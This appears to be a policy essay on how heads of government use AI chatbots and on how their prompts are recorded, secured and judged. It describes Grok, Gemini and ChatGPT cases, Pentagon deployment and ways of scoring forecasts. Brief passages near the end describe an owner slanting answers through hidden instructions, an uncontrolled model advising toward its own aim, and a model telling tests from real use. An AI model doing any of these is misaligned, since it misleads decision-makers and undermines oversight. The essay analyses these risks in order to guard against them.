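On 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the top Democrats on two committees of the House of Representatives, wrote to President Trump about the report that he had consulted Grok before the capture of Maduro. In the letter, published by the House Judiciary Committee Democrats, they said that the United States owned any prompts he or his staff had submitted to a chatbot as part of their official duties, along with the answers. They said the White House had to keep them all, whether from Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity.

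Their legal basis was the Presidential Records Act, which Congress passed after Richard Nixon tried to destroy records of Watergate. The Act covers documentary material that the president and close staff create or receive in their official duties. A typed question about how Venezuelans would react to an American raid easily fits that description.

Besides the legal issues, Raskin and Garcia were concerned that Trump had consulted Grok but not Congress, even though chatbots make mistakes. They also warned that unsecured chatbots could expose secrets and that chatbots' makers can manipulate the answers. For example, Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 after Elon Musk had it changed to be less "politically correct".

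The complaint about Congress has little to do with AI, since it would be just as strong if Trump had consulted only his generals. The letter cites the Chinese ship and the school in Minab to show that chatbots are error-prone, but as The Korea Times points out, neither case establishes any role for Grok. The argument about manipulation is the best reason to keep the prompts. An investigator who had the exact wording of Trump's question could put it to several other models and see whether Grok's answer stood out. Otherwise, nobody can tell an honest forecast from one that suited the company's owner, who was in the room.

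Raskin and Garcia asked the White House to preserve the chats and to give a closed-door briefing by 11 November on the president's use of AI and the rules for storing prompts, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump's* (2026). They didn't ask for the chats to be made public.

A White House official told Politico that "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law," as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*.

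Whether that amounts to agreement depends on which records the White House thinks the law requires it to keep. Earlier in the year, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. White House lawyers then told staff that they need only keep text messages about official business if these were the sole record of an official action or otherwise unique, according to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). CREW is a watchdog group and one of the parties suing over the policy, but the judge agreed with it and on 20 May ordered officials to follow the Act while the case continued.

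The government appealed, and at a hearing in October the appeal judges pressed its lawyer hard on where a president's power over official papers would end (Law360, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). In *Do Americans own the president's papers?*, Johnson (2026) says the case could still reach the Supreme Court.

The lawyers' memo encouraged staff to write up their text messages in an email or memo instead of saving them. If aides treated chatbots the same way, they could ask for advice, summarise it and delete the conversation. Even an accurate summary could leave out the wording of the question, which can determine the answer.

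The Act has another gap even if it survives. If Trump spoke to Grok through Musk's phone or account, the White House may never have had a copy of the exchange. The only log would belong to xAI, and a president's conversation with a visitor isn't a document.

The two congressmen had little power to insist in October. Cortellessa noted that both would be in line to chair their committees if the Democrats won the House in the November midterms, and a chair can usually issue subpoenas. The Democrats won the midterms, so the White House may get the same request again as a subpoena, which is harder to ignore.

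### "I asked Gemini"

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, got into trouble for showing his AI use. On 20 October 2026, the head of his government's newly created Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attended a cabinet meeting. The opposition objected that the agency's head should keep away from the president and his ministers because the agency might one day have to investigate them. The next day Lee posted on X an answer from Google's chatbot under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to the answer, the law on government organisation puts the agency under the president's authority, so the objection contradicted the law.

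Yi (2026) reports in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* that President Lee's opponents also asked Gemini. One opposition leader said he got a warning from Gemini that attendance could make the agency look less independent. A second politician got the answer that regular attendance was inappropriate, and a third reported getting the answer that Lee's suspended criminal trials should "of course" resume. Na Kyung-won, an opposition legislator, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee Jun-seok, who once led a smaller opposition party, asked why the country didn't just replace the president with Gemini.

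Some of these answers don't conflict. A law can permit an agency head to attend cabinet even if attending makes the agency look partisan. Lee had asked about the law, while his critics had asked about appearances, and each side published its answer as though it also settled the other's question. Researchers quoted by Han point out that even identical questions can produce different answers.

Lee's office replied that he had checked facts about the law and had not asked AI how to govern. It added that he had taken the same position in a televised cabinet meeting on 13 October, eight days before the post. This is a good defence against the charge that Gemini was running the country, but it also means the advice had no effect on his decision.

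The president's office had more trouble explaining which words were Lee's and which were Gemini's. *李대통령 "중수청장 국무회의 배석불가는 억지"…AI답변 공개* (임, 2026) attributed to Gemini a line that dismissed the objection as unconstitutional nonsense. *이재명 대통령 'AI 답변' 논란에...오늘 청와대가 밝힌 입장* (김, 2026) reports that an official said a day later that the phrase was Lee's own judgement and that the post had not simply copied Gemini's answer. A journalist who read the post on the day it appeared had apparently mistaken the president's opinion for Gemini's.

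Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its governance, answered a Korean reporter's questions about the affair. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) argues that people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check the sources and judge the interpretation, and that leaders and experts should set an example. By that standard, Lee did better than a president who uses a chatbot and refuses to say how.

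But Bryson also warns that naming the chatbot isn't enough. A model may cite a source it didn't use to produce its answer, so somebody has to check the answer against the source. This would have been easy in Lee's case, because the source was a public statute. He could have quoted the relevant article without mentioning Gemini, and his critics would have had to argue about the law. There may be no such document for a forecast of how a rival will react to sanctions. In that case, showing one's sources means publishing the question, the full answer and the name of the model.

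Bryson doubts there is a simple way to monitor whether leaders use AI well, and has more faith in institutions that hold powerful people to account. When an answer is hard to find, Bryson asks several independent models, preferably from different countries. Lee's opponents unintentionally showed why asking more than one question also helps.

### The minister's log and the aide on the train

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, did not choose to publish his ChatGPT history. A January 2025 request for all of it failed, partly because separating his official prompts from his personal ones would have cost too much. A second request asked only for what he had written as secretary of state, and his department, DSIT, released that on 11 March in *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025).

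The release surprised specialists because British ministers' search histories generally stay private. According to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*, officials had successfully argued that a search doesn't create new information. That argument is weaker for a chatbot, which writes a new answer each time.

Kyle's questions about small businesses, podcasts and scientific terms were harmless, but newspapers enjoyed reporting the ones about podcasts. Releasing his prompts also made it possible for others to help him improve them. The programmer Simon Willison used them in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (Willison, 2025) to explain how a minister could write better prompts.

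In November 2026 a passenger on a train photographed an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham using ChatGPT on a speech to the Welsh Labour conference. Lloyd (2026) reports in *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* that the aide had asked how to make the speech "a little more emotive". After the Mail on Sunday printed the pictures, Downing Street said that the prime minister wrote most of his own speeches and that the aide had only wanted feedback on a finished draft. None of the chatbot's suggestions made it into the speech, according to New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026).

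The chatbot was used to polish a speech, not to give strategic advice, and it is hard to see whom that could have harmed. The prime minister's office still had to issue a statement on a Sunday. If polishing a speech can lead to that, an adviser who is thinking of asking a chatbot about sanctions will at least want to sit where nobody can see the screen.

Downing Street said that the draft already existed and the suggestions went unused, and Lee's office in Seoul said that he had already made up his mind. Sweden's Ulf Kristersson had likewise described his use of chatbots as getting a second opinion. In each case the acceptable explanation was that AI had made little or no difference. That may be true every time, but politicians would have a strong reason to give the same explanation if it were false, so their public statements are poor evidence of how much they rely on AI.

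This standard is also odd because it would most embarrass a minister who used the advice well, by asking for it, finding it better than the original plan and changing course.

### Better use, or less visible use?

Disclosure rules could improve how leaders use AI, because leaders would expect questions about it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a similar effect in 2000 on students who did simulated flying tasks with an unreliable automated aid. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same effect.

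The effect of accountability depends on what leaders have to answer for. A minister who expects to be asked whether they checked AI advice against the embassy's report has a reason to check it, but one who expects to be asked whether they used a chatbot has a reason to hide it by using a private phone.

Britain's experience after the Kyle release is mostly discouraging. The disclosure prompted officials across several departments to reconsider what they had been typing into chatbots, according to PRII's *AI Transparency* (2025), which summarizes a Guardian report. Some may have started writing more careful prompts, but others may have stopped using chatbots or changed devices. When someone requested the AI prompts of four other ministers in Kyle's department, DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held such information but refused to release it, saying the request was too burdensome. Chris Stokel-Walker,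 the journalist who made the original request, wrote in New Scientist that December that the government had become much cagier.

This shows that the department released less, not that ministers used AI less or worse. Nobody has compared prompts from before and after March 2025, and the refusals prevent outsiders from doing so.

Leaders who expect to lose trust by disclosing their AI use are probably right. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in 2025 that in thirteen experiments, people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who didn't, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use. Disclosure therefore helps a leader preserve trust only if discovery is likely. A rule that makes discovery more likely could encourage leaders to disclose, but only if it also covers AI use on private accounts.

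The US Federal Reserve is a closer comparison for powerful people whose advice becomes public. In 1993 its interest-rate committee agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings with a five-year delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared what members said before and after the change. Newer members, who had the most reason to worry about their reputations, prepared more thoroughly and brought more figures, but they also became less willing to join open debate. The researchers concluded that the benefits somewhat outweighed the drawbacks.

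The five-year delay before publication probably helped, because by then few opponents could use an awkward remark for short-term political gain. The Fed also recorded the meetings itself, so members couldn't move the discussion elsewhere as easily as a minister can switch to another app.

This favours requiring leaders to save their AI prompts and the answers immediately, but publish them only later. Meanwhile, an inspector or a legislative committee could read them in private. Ministers would worry less about headlines saying they had consulted AI, though they would still have to fear informed questions about how they used its advice. They would also have more reason to use the official system if it protected them from worse exposure on a private one. The Presidential Records Act already works roughly like this, since the public generally can't request a president's papers until five years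 after the president leaves office. The same rule would be reasonable for chatbot logs, provided that the White House still has to obey it.

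## How do secrecy and security rules slow or distort adoption?

Many strategic questions involve secret information, which governments usually allow only on approved systems. In the United States, the first leading chatbot models took nearly two years to get from public release to a top secret network, but a newer one took five weeks. The Pentagon's most widely used AI platform still covered only unclassified work at the end of August 2026.

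### From public release to a secret network

The Pentagon sorts computing services by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, level 6 covers information up to secret, and level 7 covers highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). A commercial model usually reaches a classified network in these steps:

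1. The supplier installs the model in a separate government cloud. For top secret work the cloud is air-gapped, which means that it has no connection to the internet.
2. Security officials examine the service. The Defense Information Systems Agency does this for levels 4 to 6, while top secret work has to meet a separate intelligence standard.
3. If the service passes, it gets a provisional authorisation, which lets each part of the department authorise its own use, as wesand (2024), in *Azure OpenAI now authorized as a service at DoD IL4 and IL5*, explains on a Microsoft blog.
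4. A command connects the model to its data, tests it and trains its staff.
5. When the supplier releases a better model, someone has to bring it in and repeat at least some of the checks.

Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 in an air-gapped top secret cloud in May 2024 (DefenseScoop, *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use*, 2024), but officials couldn't use it for real work until the service was accredited. It was approved for sensitive unclassified work in September 2024, top secret work in January 2025 and secret work in February 2025 (Phillips, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*, 2025).

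Security approval is mostly about whether a system will leak data or let intruders in. It provides very little evidence of whether the model can predict what a rival government will do. A commander could easily mistake approval for a sign that the model's predictions are accurate, much as the West Point cadets gave more weight to an advisor labelled "tested" that was no more accurate than the other one.

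### The delay has shrunk, at least for some models

| Model | Public release | Available on | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Top secret cloud, January 2025 | 22 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Top secret cloud, January 2025 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Secret and top secret clouds, 15 January 2026 | 35 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | GenAI.mil (level 5), April 2026 | 8 weeks |

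The January 2025 date comes from DefenseScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*. The dates for GPT-5.2 come from Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026). GPT-4 had to wait while officials approved the whole service. That service was already in place by the time of GPT-5.2, so Microsoft probably only had to add the model.

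The 35 days are a best case, because "available" means that a customer could switch the model on, and planners still couldn't use it if their command hadn't authorised it. ChatGPT took much longer to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. OpenAI announced the plan on 9 February 2026 and later promised "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). ChatGPT went live there on 31 August, initially with version 5.4, although OpenAI had already updated the model to 5.6 (DefenseScoop, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

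Defence secretary Pete Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their public release. His AI strategy of 9 January 2026, a memo from what the administration calls the Department of War (2026), makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. It lists security authorisations, testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and lets a monthly board waive any requirement that isn't in law. Some of those requirements are surely pointless, but it is a mistake to treat testing as mere paperwork, because it is also how the department would find out that a model gives bad advice.

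Shortening the delay further would gain little. If a supplier releases a better model every 60 days, officials facing an eight-month delay are always about four versions behind. With a 35-day delay, they are one version behind for 35 days out of every 60. Cutting the delay to 30 days would give them the newest model for only five more days in each cycle.

In civilian agencies, budgeting can delay AI adoption longer than secrecy does. Brookings notes that federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, so agencies have to guess what AI will be able to do by the time that year starts. Nearly 60% of the AI uses whose status agencies reported had not moved past the pilot stage.

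### Two million users on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened to a workforce of about three million on 9 December 2025, offering Google's Gemini. It had 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month (Nextgov, 2026, *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*). The total reached 1.5 million in June and 1.7 million by the end of August. In September a senior official reported more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

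Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said the department had only 80,000 AI users in December. He told an audience in June that staff hadn't known where to find the tools or what they could use them for, so "we just blew through that" (DefenseScoop (2026)). His account suggests that confusion about the rules kept more people away than distrust of AI did.

The user numbers exaggerate how much people depend on the platform, though. Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI every day. A month earlier, the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* reported that 1.3 million people had used the platform, with "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. Even 99 million prompts would average about 76 per person, or fewer than four a week.

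The department's examples don't involve strategy either. A Navy recruiting office built a personnel database in three months, and a laboratory director drafted statements of work in hours instead of weeks. These savings are real, but planners can't use a level 5 system for secret war plans.

Classified versions have come more slowly than officials promised. In December 2025 Michael spoke of reaching all three million users, at different classification levels, in the coming "days and weeks" (Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025)). By May 2026 the department had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on level 6 and 7 networks, but Federal News Network reported that it was unclear when the models would arrive. ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil at level 5 in August. Some classified work used AI during this time through other systems, such as Maven.

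### A model outside lacks the facts, and one inside is hard to check

Suppose the foreign minister asks a public chatbot about the export ban, and it estimates a 70% chance of retaliation. The chatbot's reasoning is sound, but it lacks the most important evidence, a secret report from the minister's embassy that the rival's leaders have told their ministries to avoid a quarrel. If the embassy would be ten times as likely to get such a report when no retaliation is coming, the report changes the odds of retaliation from 7:3 to 0.7:3, and the chance falls to about 19%.

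The minister can make that adjustment without telling the chatbot anything. Adjusting for fifty secret reports that partly contradict one another is much harder, and that is when a model that can read them all would be useful.

A model on the secret network can read secret reports, but far fewer people can check its answers. Outside researchers can't ask it the same question ten times and publish the mistakes, as anyone can with a public model. They can test the public version, but the results apply only partly, because the classified one draws on different documents and may have extra training for military work.

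Secrecy also distorts what people hear about results. If a model correctly predicted a rival's move from intercepted messages, the agency would keep quiet to avoid warning the rival about the intercepts. Failures get out more easily, because an angry or frightened official may call a reporter, as seems to have happened with the false report about the Chinese ship. The public record therefore probably makes classified AI look worse than it is. Inside the agencies, it may look better than it is, since officers like to talk about their successes and can avoid talking about their failures. But even successes may not become widely known there, because other teams may lack the clearance to hear about them.

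Agencies could get round part of this by publishing scores without the questions. Researchers did something similar for the intelligence agencies' classified prediction market.

### What a supplier could learn or change

A question to a chatbot can itself reveal a secret. Anyone who saw the question Trump asked in December 2025 about capturing Maduro would have learned that he was considering it. In their October letter to Trump, the House Judiciary Committee Democrats argued that unsecured chatbots create this kind of risk. They pointed out that Musk has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies, and cited a soldier charged with using classified information to bet on Maduro's fall.

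The soldier's case shows that advance knowledge of the operation was worth money, though it involved no chatbot. The point about China is weaker because the letter contains no evidence that Musk or his company passed anything on. Musk was also at the meeting, so he would have heard the question even if Grok had kept no record of it.

Approved systems protect fairly well against leaks. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT keeps data inside its own environment and doesn't use it for training, according to Fortune (2026). But this doesn't prevent slanted answers. An owner can change how a chatbot answers by adding a few hidden instructions, without training a new model. When Musk's company made Grok less "politically correct" in 2025, the public noticed quickly because the results were extreme. A small bias would be much harder to spot. If a minister drops any ban with more than a 50% risk of retaliation,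 an owner who wanted to stop a ban would only have to move the forecast from 45% to 55%, and nobody could tell from one answer that anything was wrong.

An air gap helps here too, because a supplier can't secretly alter a copy it can't reach, and officials can keep using the version they tested. Every update gives the supplier another chance to change something, so Hegseth's 30-day target increases this risk.

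Governments can also influence a model's answers. Hegseth's memo bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" and orders benchmarks for objectivity. Such benchmarks are reasonable if they test well-established facts. But if officials mark a model down for answers they dislike, they will buy models whose answers match their own views.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Distrust of a supplier led to a lawsuit in 2026. Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, and its contracts banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January memo called for "any lawful use" terms in all AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept them, and Amodei refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In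 early March Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a status the government normally gives to foreign firms. The department then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

In May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told an appeals court that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might draw new "red lines" later. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department that didn't trust Claude could simply stop buying it (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

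Hegseth had used two different laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the dispute went to two courts (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*). In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one label as unconstitutional retaliation against a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work that the contract allowed (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still open on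 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

The Pentagon has a point that a commander can't plan around a tool whose maker might object halfway through a war. Anthropic also reasonably argues that its two limits were in the contract from the start and that a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The banned uses have little to do with strategic advice, but people who wanted Claude's advice lost access along with everyone else.

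Changing models affects trust because officers can't simply transfer what they have learned about one model to the next. A planner who had spent a year learning where Claude goes wrong had to start again with a model that makes different mistakes. Federal News Network reported that many in government thought Claude was better than its competitors, and military users were slow to give it up. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, and the department was still moving classified work to other suppliers later that month.

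### Domestic and self-hosted models

For most other governments, the best-known suppliers are foreign, and the US government could in principle order an American company to hand over data or cut off a customer. Some governments therefore prefer a domestic company. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Others buy American technology but run it in their own countries. In 2025 the company that runs the German armed forces' computers ordered an air-gapped version of Google's cloud.

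A government can also use an open model, which its developer lets anyone download and run. Swiss public universities released one called Apertus in September 2025 and published how they trained it. A ministry that runs such a model on its own machines sends no prompts to the developer, and it can keep the same version for years while the model builds up a track record.

However, these models tend to be weaker than the best commercial ones, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese. A European ministry could run a Chinese model without sending any data to China, but it would struggle to rule out a bias that the developer had trained into the model.

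I still expect a somewhat weaker model to be the better advisor in many cases, because officials can tell it more. In the export ban example, a mediocre model that had read the embassy's report would probably give better advice than a brilliant one that hadn't.

### Models that only the laboratories can use

The heads of AI companies can use a new model before its public release, while officials get it only afterwards. If a company works with a model for four months before releasing it, and the classified network gets it 35 days after release, officials are about five months behind the company. Faster authorisation can shorten only the 35 days.

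The gap may become much larger. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees think releasing the strongest would be unsafe.

If the companies kept such models to themselves, reforming security approvals would not give ministers access to them. Officials would have to negotiate limits on a dangerous model with a company that could ask the model for advice on the negotiation. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, but that doesn't mean officials can ask those models for advice.

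However, a more powerful model is not necessarily a better advisor. If its developers can't fully control it, it might give persuasive advice that serves an aim of its own, and a chief executive would have trouble noticing. Officials who can't use the model at least avoid that danger. It's also unknown whether any company head has asked one of these models about strategy.

### Why leaders turn to consumer chatbots

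Anyone who finds the official system slow, out of date or missing can use a consumer chatbot on their phone. According to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform*, one reason to offer approved versions of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil is that staff then don't have to rely on the consumer versions. There are no public figures for how many officials use consumer chatbots against the rules, but senior people can do so more easily than their staff because fewer colleagues will tell them to stop.

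Senior officials can also get exceptions to the rules. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the American government's cyber defence agency, had put sensitive but unclassified contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. His department blocked ChatGPT for most staff, but he had asked for an exception and got one. If the head of a cyber defence agency thought the public tool was worth requesting, a foreign minister in a hurry probably would too.

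Leaders can leave secrets out of their questions to an AI model, as Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson did, according to his spokesman. But the advice is then worse, because the model gets a vaguer question and fewer facts. Including the secrets improves the advice but gives away more. The only way to avoid this trade-off is to provide an approved system that is good enough for people to prefer it.

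Trump's session with Grok took place about eight months before the Pentagon offered Grok even for sensitive unclassified work. Faster approval might not have made a difference, because Grok's owner had come to the Oval Office and Trump didn't have to look for a chatbot himself.

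## What would give leaders good reason to trust an AI advisor?

A foreign minister may be able to ask an approved AI system on a secret network about an export ban, but needs evidence of how well the system does on similar questions to have good reason to trust its answer. Some ways of building trust produce this evidence, while others mostly make people more willing to follow the advice, which helps only if the advice is good.

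### Scored forecasts

A ministry can record an AI's forecasts and check them against events using the Brier score, as IARPA's tournament did. The score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70% forecast of retaliation scores 0.09 if the rival retaliates and 0.49 if it doesn't. An advisor that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

Exaggeration doesn't pay under this rule. Suppose that the true chance of retaliation is 70%. The expected scores are:

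- forecasting 70%: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21
- forecasting 90%: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

The bolder forecast scores no better than always forecasting 50%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, prove more generally that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. A supplier therefore can't improve its model's score by making the model sound more decisive.

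They also split the score into parts, which matters because an advisor can be well calibrated and still useless. If 30% of all sanctions provoke retaliation, an advisor that answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't help a minister choose between two bans. A good advisor must also give higher probabilities to the cases that end in retaliation than to those that don't.

### How long a track record takes

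Suppose that an AI model and a ministry's own experts forecast the same questions, and the ministry compares their Brier scores on each one. As an illustration, say that the AI is better by 0.03 on average and that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the experts still win many single questions. The ministry wants an 80% chance of detecting the AI's advantage. It uses a test at the 5% level, which would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. The number of resolved questions it needs is:

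((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 350

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Building the record takes nearly three years at ten questions a month, but less than a month at 100 a week if the questions are independent. A hundred forecasts about one crisis may all fail together, so they provide far less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

A gap of 0.03 is fairly large. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite early results from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, in which the best human forecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121, a gap of 0.025. Those forecasters later led the best AI models by 0.017, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. If the other inputs stayed the same, the ministry would need about 1,100 questions to detect a gap of 0.017, which would take nine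 years at ten questions a month.

However, a minister who only has to decide which advisor to rely on can act sooner. With the original inputs, the AI would have about a 95% chance of being ahead after one year and 120 questions, even though the formal test would have less than a 40% chance of detecting its advantage. If the real gap is much smaller, the worse advisor is more likely to be ahead, but choosing it does less harm.

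The smaller the gap between two forecasters, the more questions it takes to tell which is better, as results from the forecasting website Metaculus illustrate. In the second quarter of 2025, its team of professional forecasters beat the best AI bots by about 20 points on Metaculus's own scale, and 93 questions were enough to establish the lead. In spring 2026 the lead was 1.25 points, and 99 questions were too few to show which team was better.

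### What the public scores cover

By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments like IARPA's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports this result, and also that its human forecasts date from 2024.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But its complaint about the questions is hard to dismiss, since one was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which has little bearing on most ministers' decisions.

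Some systems may also score well by copying prediction-market prices. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices testers had shown it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants had reliably beaten the prices they received. The superforecasters hadn't either, so this is a poor argument for preferring humans. But it matters to a minister planning a secret ban, because no market has a price for the ban. The minister should ask how the system scores on questions about government behaviour when it has no price to copy.

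### Running the AI silently beside the staff

A ministry can get more relevant evidence by asking the AI the same questions it asks its human advisors and sealing the AI's answers. The minister then makes decisions using only the human advice. Months later, the ministry unseals the answers and compares both sets of forecasts with what happened. Because the answers are sealed, a bad model can do no harm during the trial, and staff can't copy from it.

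Metaculus's tournaments come fairly close to this, since the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Foresight Arena prevents later tampering by having each forecaster submit a coded fingerprint of its predictions before the deadline and reveal the predictions afterwards. A ministry could do the same with a locked file and a date stamp.

In a silent trial, where ministers don't see the AI's advice, the ministry can score only the forecasts for the course it took. Ministers tend to avoid the courses that look most dangerous, so forecasts about those often go unscored. The trial also can't show how ministers will respond once they read the advice, and an accurate forecast does little good if a minister accepts it only when it is convenient.

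### Small decisions first

Trials on low-stakes choices fill part of that gap because people act on the advice and see the result. A minister could begin with minor customs disputes, where a mistake would require only an apology. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Perry, an Air Force officer, suggests that commanders treat a language model as a junior lieutenant and judge its character, its competence and how well they can control it.

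A good record on small decisions can also mislead leaders. A lieutenant who runs a supply depot carefully will probably be careful elsewhere, but a model that plans deliveries perfectly may still misjudge a rival government, because the two tasks depend on different knowledge. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems often fail in settings unlike their training data, and distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. The small decisions therefore need to resemble the large ones. For example, predicting how a rival's trade ministry will answer a customs complaint is a fair test of whether a model can predict the rival's response to sanctions.

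The evidence for this method is thin. The US Army War College's trial showed that officers could get used to an advisor within days, but nobody reported whether their plans improved.

### Adjustments and explanations

People use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had already shown that people quickly abandon a model after seeing its mistakes. In the three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they found that participants who could modify the algorithm's forecasts chose it considerably more often, and forecast better as a result.

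*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the test with 180 people. When they could adjust the predictions within a limit, 73.9% chose to rely on the model, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. Showing people how the model worked made little difference. About 64% chose to rely on it when it was transparent and 60% when it was opaque, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

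Letting people adjust a good model's forecasts makes them more willing to use it, but the same would presumably be true of a bad model. A minister can always overrule a chatbot, and the ministry can check whether this helps. If it recorded the model's forecast, the minister's adjusted forecast and the outcome for a hundred questions, it could see whether the adjustments had made the forecasts more accurate.

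Having the AI explain its answers is a more popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, people used an AI about as accurate as they were to help them answer law-school admission questions and judge the tone of reviews. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve the results of people and AI working together. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the experiment with West Point cadets, cite research in which simplistic or very demanding explanations encouraged misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

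CSET warns that language models may also invent justifications. The useful parts of an explanation are those someone can check, as with the counter-arguments that Sweden's Ulf Kristersson asked chatbots for. If an official finds that the precedents in the model's explanation are real and relevant, the minister has learned something about the ban and has a little more reason to trust the model.

### Training and independent testing

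Training can teach leaders where a model tends to fail, but there is little proof that such training works on them, and the comparison of cadets with the public couldn't show whether it does.

Training may matter more as the advisor gets better. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. After seeing many good answers, people stop looking for bad ones. In a 2008 study by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, operators of a simulated life-support system checked their automated aid's advice more thoroughly if they had seen it fail during training. A ministry could copy this by planting a few wrong forecasts in an exercise, then showing ministers which ones they had accepted.

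CSET recommends examinations for people who operate decision-support systems in lethal operations, and regular certification of the units that use them. Ministers are unlikely to take such an examination, but their staff might.

Independent testers have no product to sell and can keep their questions secret, so a supplier can't train its model on the answers. But much outside testing is for danger rather than the quality of advice. For instance, when Anthropic assessed the risks of its Claude Fable 5.1 model, it cited tests by the research group METR that can't show whether the model understands sanctions. Government policy has a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that ranks courses of action for a commander.

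A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic reports that the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only a modest effect on its behaviour. Mixing test questions into a ministry's ordinary queries, in the same format, would make them harder for the model to recognise.

### The aide who vouches for the system

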